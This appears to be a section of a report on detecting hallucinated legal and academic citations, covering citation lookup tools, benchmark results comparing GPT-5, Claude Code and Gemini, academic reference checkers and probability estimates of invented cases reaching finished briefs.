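Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. ChatGPT could answer only from what it had retained in training, so the check had the same gaps as the original answer. An index avoids this problem because obscure cases are as easy to find in it as famous ones. If the index is complete, a missing entry proves that the case doesn't exist. Karbasi and colleagues' impossibility result concerns detectors that see only true examples. It doesn't apply here because a complete index also shows which citations are false.

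Liu and colleagues measured how much looking up sources helps a model find errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed before chatbots were common and put errors into half of them. They added 300 descriptions of court holdings that older models had written for Dahl and colleagues' study. On the 390 items they kept for testing, GPT-5 found 58% of the errors unaided and 84% when it could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. In both conditions, about six in ten of the errors it flagged were false alarms.

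### From the text to the right record

A full check of a case citation has five steps:

1. Extract the citation from the text.
2. Convert it to a standard form, such as "576 U.S. 644" for "576 US 644".
3. Look up the volume, reporter and page.
4. Compare the names, court and year with the record.
5. Compare any quotation, and the claimed holding, with the opinion.

CourtListener's free lookup tool does the first three and returns the matching record. Its index held nearly ten million citations at its launch, according to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup API* (2024), and now holds about 18.1 million. The tool's current documentation, Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, lists five possible results:

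| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Found | 576 U.S. 644, which is *Obergefell v. Hodges* |
| Not found | 1 U.S. 200 |
| Unknown reporter | 33 Umbrella 422 |
| More than one match | 1 H. 150, where "H." could mean Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports |
| Not looked up | Any citation after the 250th in a single request |

Software that uses the tool must not count the last result as a pass. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations.

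The tool also skips statutes, law journals, and the short forms "id." and "supra", which lawyers use to refer back to a source already cited. Skipping the short forms doesn't affect checking whether a case exists, but a checker that doesn't trace an "id." back to its source will miss a false quotation attached to it.

#### Real cases that the index lacks

No free index of American cases is complete. Of the 27,949 distinct citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from briefs, CourtListener lacked 2,854, or about 10%. Most of these were Westlaw or Lexis numbers, which lawyers use for opinions that don't appear in a printed reporter. When a journalist tried a checker built on CourtListener, it caught all the invented citations but gave the same "not found" message for real cases that had only a Westlaw number, according to LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI a Fail Safe Against AI Citation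 Hallucinations* (2025).

A checker should therefore report "not found" separately from "invented", and look elsewhere before deciding that a citation is invented. Models differ in how well they do this. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 real citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, flagged 11% when running Opus 4.8.

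GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 from other sources. For *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, it found a document from another federal case that cited the same decision. This is good evidence that the decision exists if a judge wrote the document, but weak evidence if the document is another lawyer's brief, because invented cases can spread from one brief to the next.

#### Real pages with the wrong case

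Finding an opinion at the cited volume and page doesn't show that it is the cited case. The invented *Zicherman* citation in *Mata* leads to an unrelated opinion, so a checker that looked only for an opinion at that location would pass it. Searching by name could also miss the error, because it would find the real *Zicherman* decision. To catch it, a checker has to compare the cited name, court and year with the opinion at that volume and page.

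The comparison can't be too strict either. The checker in the LawSites test rejected *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice*, a real case, because the brief abbreviated its name.

### How many errors the legal checkers catch

Liu and colleagues gave the models up to 30 steps to check each excerpt. The table shows the share of each type of error that three of the systems found, and how many of the errors they flagged were real.

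| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Name of a different case | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Wrong pinpoint page | 53% | 4% | 19% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% | 79% |
| Misdescribed holding | 83% | 66% | 60% |
| Alarms that were right | 41% | 76% | 17% |

The first row is probably too optimistic. The researchers used reporters that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", to make sure that the invented citations were false. A program with a list of reporters could reject these without looking anything up, but chatbots usually pair a real reporter with a plausible page. The second row is closer to what happened in *Mata*, where several invented case names had citations that led to the pages of real cases.

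Wrong page citations are hard to catch because free databases often leave out the page numbers of the printed reporters. About 20% of the opinions the systems retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. Wider access to the official versions would fix this, but better models won't.

A database that gives people good access may still not help software check citations. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson praise CanLII, a free database of Canadian court decisions, but note that it doesn't allow automated agents to use it.

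A model can now run these lookups while it drafts. In *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*, O'Diah (2026) announced a free connector that lets Claude search the database and verify citations. Claude Code used a similar connector in Liu and colleagues' test, but 21.5% of its requests to CourtListener were invalid because it called the tools without looking up their instructions.

### Checkers for academic references

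No single index covers all academic references, so checkers usually search several. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) introduced a free tool that compares a reference with records in Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) independently tested this tool and four others on 104 hand-checked references. Of these, 33 had problems, ranging from wrong authors to works that nobody could verify.

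| Tool | Problem references caught | Sound references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% |

HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than bad ones, so its flags did not help identify bad references in this set. This may be partly because it is designed for papers in the format of one family of computational linguistics conferences. The sample is also small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from a single document.

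Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors partly to software that misreads references in PDF files and partly to incomplete databases. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that the CiteAudit researchers, whose larger test set has 6,475 real and 2,967 fake citations, also found that existing checkers tend to fail when formatting varies.

False alarms matter most when invented references are rare. Suppose 40 of 10,000 references don't exist, close to the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv. At RefChecker's detection and false-alarm rates, an editor would catch about 39 of them but also have to review about 5,000 sound references. These tools are better suited to an author checking one reference list than to a publisher screening thousands of papers.

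#### Correcting the details

A checker that finds the right record can correct a reference as well as flag it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search for the details of 931 papers in BibTeX, a standard format for references. The models got 83.6% of fields (such as author, year and page numbers) right, but only 50.9% of entries were right in every field. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, so the models still relied on memory even with search.

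The researchers then gave each model the publisher's record and asked it to revise its entry. The share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%, and the revision introduced a setback in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 4.8% when the models fetched the record and wrote the entry in a single stage. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because Rao and Callison-Burch built much of their answer key with clibib, the same program that retrieved the records.

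### Checking without a database

Before models commonly had search tools, researchers looked for ways to detect invented references by prompting the model itself. Agrawal and colleagues proposed one in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023). After the model gives a reference, a program asks it in several separate queries who wrote the work, then uses another prompt to estimate how much the answers overlap. The answers should agree if the work appeared often in the training data, and vary if the model made up the title and has to guess who wrote it.

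This test measures what the model remembers, so it can misjudge whether a paper exists. A real but obscure paper will often fail, because models can seldom name who wrote a paper with few citations. An invented paper can pass if the model gives one set of authors a high probability. If that probability is 90%, for example, three separate answers will all name the same set about 73% of the time.

Comparing citations from several models also helps. In Naser's audit, 16.5% of the titles that only one model cited matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those cited by two models and 95.6% of those cited by at least three. But keeping only the titles that models agree on discards real works that only one model cited. Agreement is probably also weaker evidence when the models are related. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared far more titles than most pairs did, and they may share mistakes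 too.

Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference. Given one reference that failed his database check and one that passed, it ranks the failed one as more suspicious 88% of the time, or 83% when the references come from a model it wasn't trained on. Short author lists and recent dates are among the features it treats as suspicious. Many real papers also have these features, so the classifier can help decide which references to look up first, but it can't replace the lookup.

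### A brief with thirty citations

Suppose a brief has 30 citations and each has a 2% chance of being invented, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is invented is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{30} \approx 45\%$$

If a check catches 95% of invented cases, each citation has only a 0.1% chance of being invented and getting through, and the chance that the finished brief contains one falls to

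$$1 - (1 - 0.02 \times 0.05)^{30} \approx 3\%$$

The 2% figure is an assumption, but it is within the range Liu and colleagues measured when they gave 92 legal drafting requests to successive free versions of ChatGPT. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or the name belonged to a different case.

| Error rate per citation | At least one error in 30, unchecked | After a 95% check |
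|---|---|---|
| 1.23% (the best GPT-4o version, 2024) | 31% | 2% |
| 2% | 45% | 3% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 87% | 9% |

A lookup that treated every missing case as invented would also raise false alarms. If the index lacks 10% of real cases, the lookup will flag about three real citations in the brief, compared with an average of 0.6 invented ones. Searching for the three or four flagged cases in a commercial database is still much less work than searching for all thirty.

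#### Why independence may fail

Invented cases tend to come in groups. A lawyer with a weak argument may ask for case after case on the same point, as Schwartz did. Suppose one brief in 20 contains 12 invented cases and the others contain none. On average, 2% of citations are still invented, but only 5% of briefs contain an invented case, instead of 45%. But even if the check catches each invented case with 95% probability, it will miss at least one of the 12 in about 46% of those briefs.

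A checker can also miss several errors at once. GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the test excerpts. Among the error types that Liu and colleagues reviewed, this limit accounted for 36.7% of the errors GPT-5 missed. The excerpts had a median of only two citations. On a full brief, a checker that ran out of steps could leave every remaining citation unchecked.

The most serious problem is that the writer and the checker may share a weakness. A 95% catch rate measured on random fakes may not apply to fakes that a model rates as plausible, especially if the same model does the checking from memory. If the catch rate fell to 50%, the chance of an invented case in the finished brief would rise from 3% to 26%. Looking up the case in an outside index avoids this problem because the index doesn't depend on the model's ratings.

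### Whether a real case supports the claim

A program needs the text of the opinion to check a quotation or a holding. Quotations are easier to check. Liu and colleagues made false quotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms. A model reading for meaning can overlook such a change, but a program that compares the words exactly will find it. The program will also flag harmless differences, such as "factchecking" for "fact checking", so someone has to review the results. When the researchers reviewed GPT-5's apparent false alarms, they found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, including misquoted words and a citation to volume 216 instead of 276.

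Holdings are harder to check, and GPT-5's 83% detection rate may overstate how well it judges them. Older models wrote 300 of the descriptions in the full dataset, and 258 of those were false, which is more than half of all the misdescribed holdings. A checker that flagged all 300 without reading any opinions would catch every false one among them and be right 86% of the time. Liu and colleagues could not measure false alarms separately for each type of error, so their results don't show how often GPT-5 would reject an accurate description of a case.

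Charlotin has built a commercial-style checker, PelAIkan, on his database of court decisions. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court had not determined whether a brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin reports that PelAIkan found at least two, along with several misrepresentations. This suggests such tools can find errors a court has not identified, but one success isn't enough to establish an error rate.

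A program can save time by finding the passage that a brief relies on and showing it next to the claim. A reader still has to decide whether the passage states the court's own view or only describes one side's argument, and whether the decision remains good law, which CourtListener doesn't record. The reader also has to check for small changes in scope. One brief in Liu and colleagues' dataset originally read, "These rules cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge." The altered version stated that no private policy could support such a claim under Kansas law. Both versions concern the same case and type of claim, but a ruling about one set of rules doesn't establish that no private policy could support a claim.
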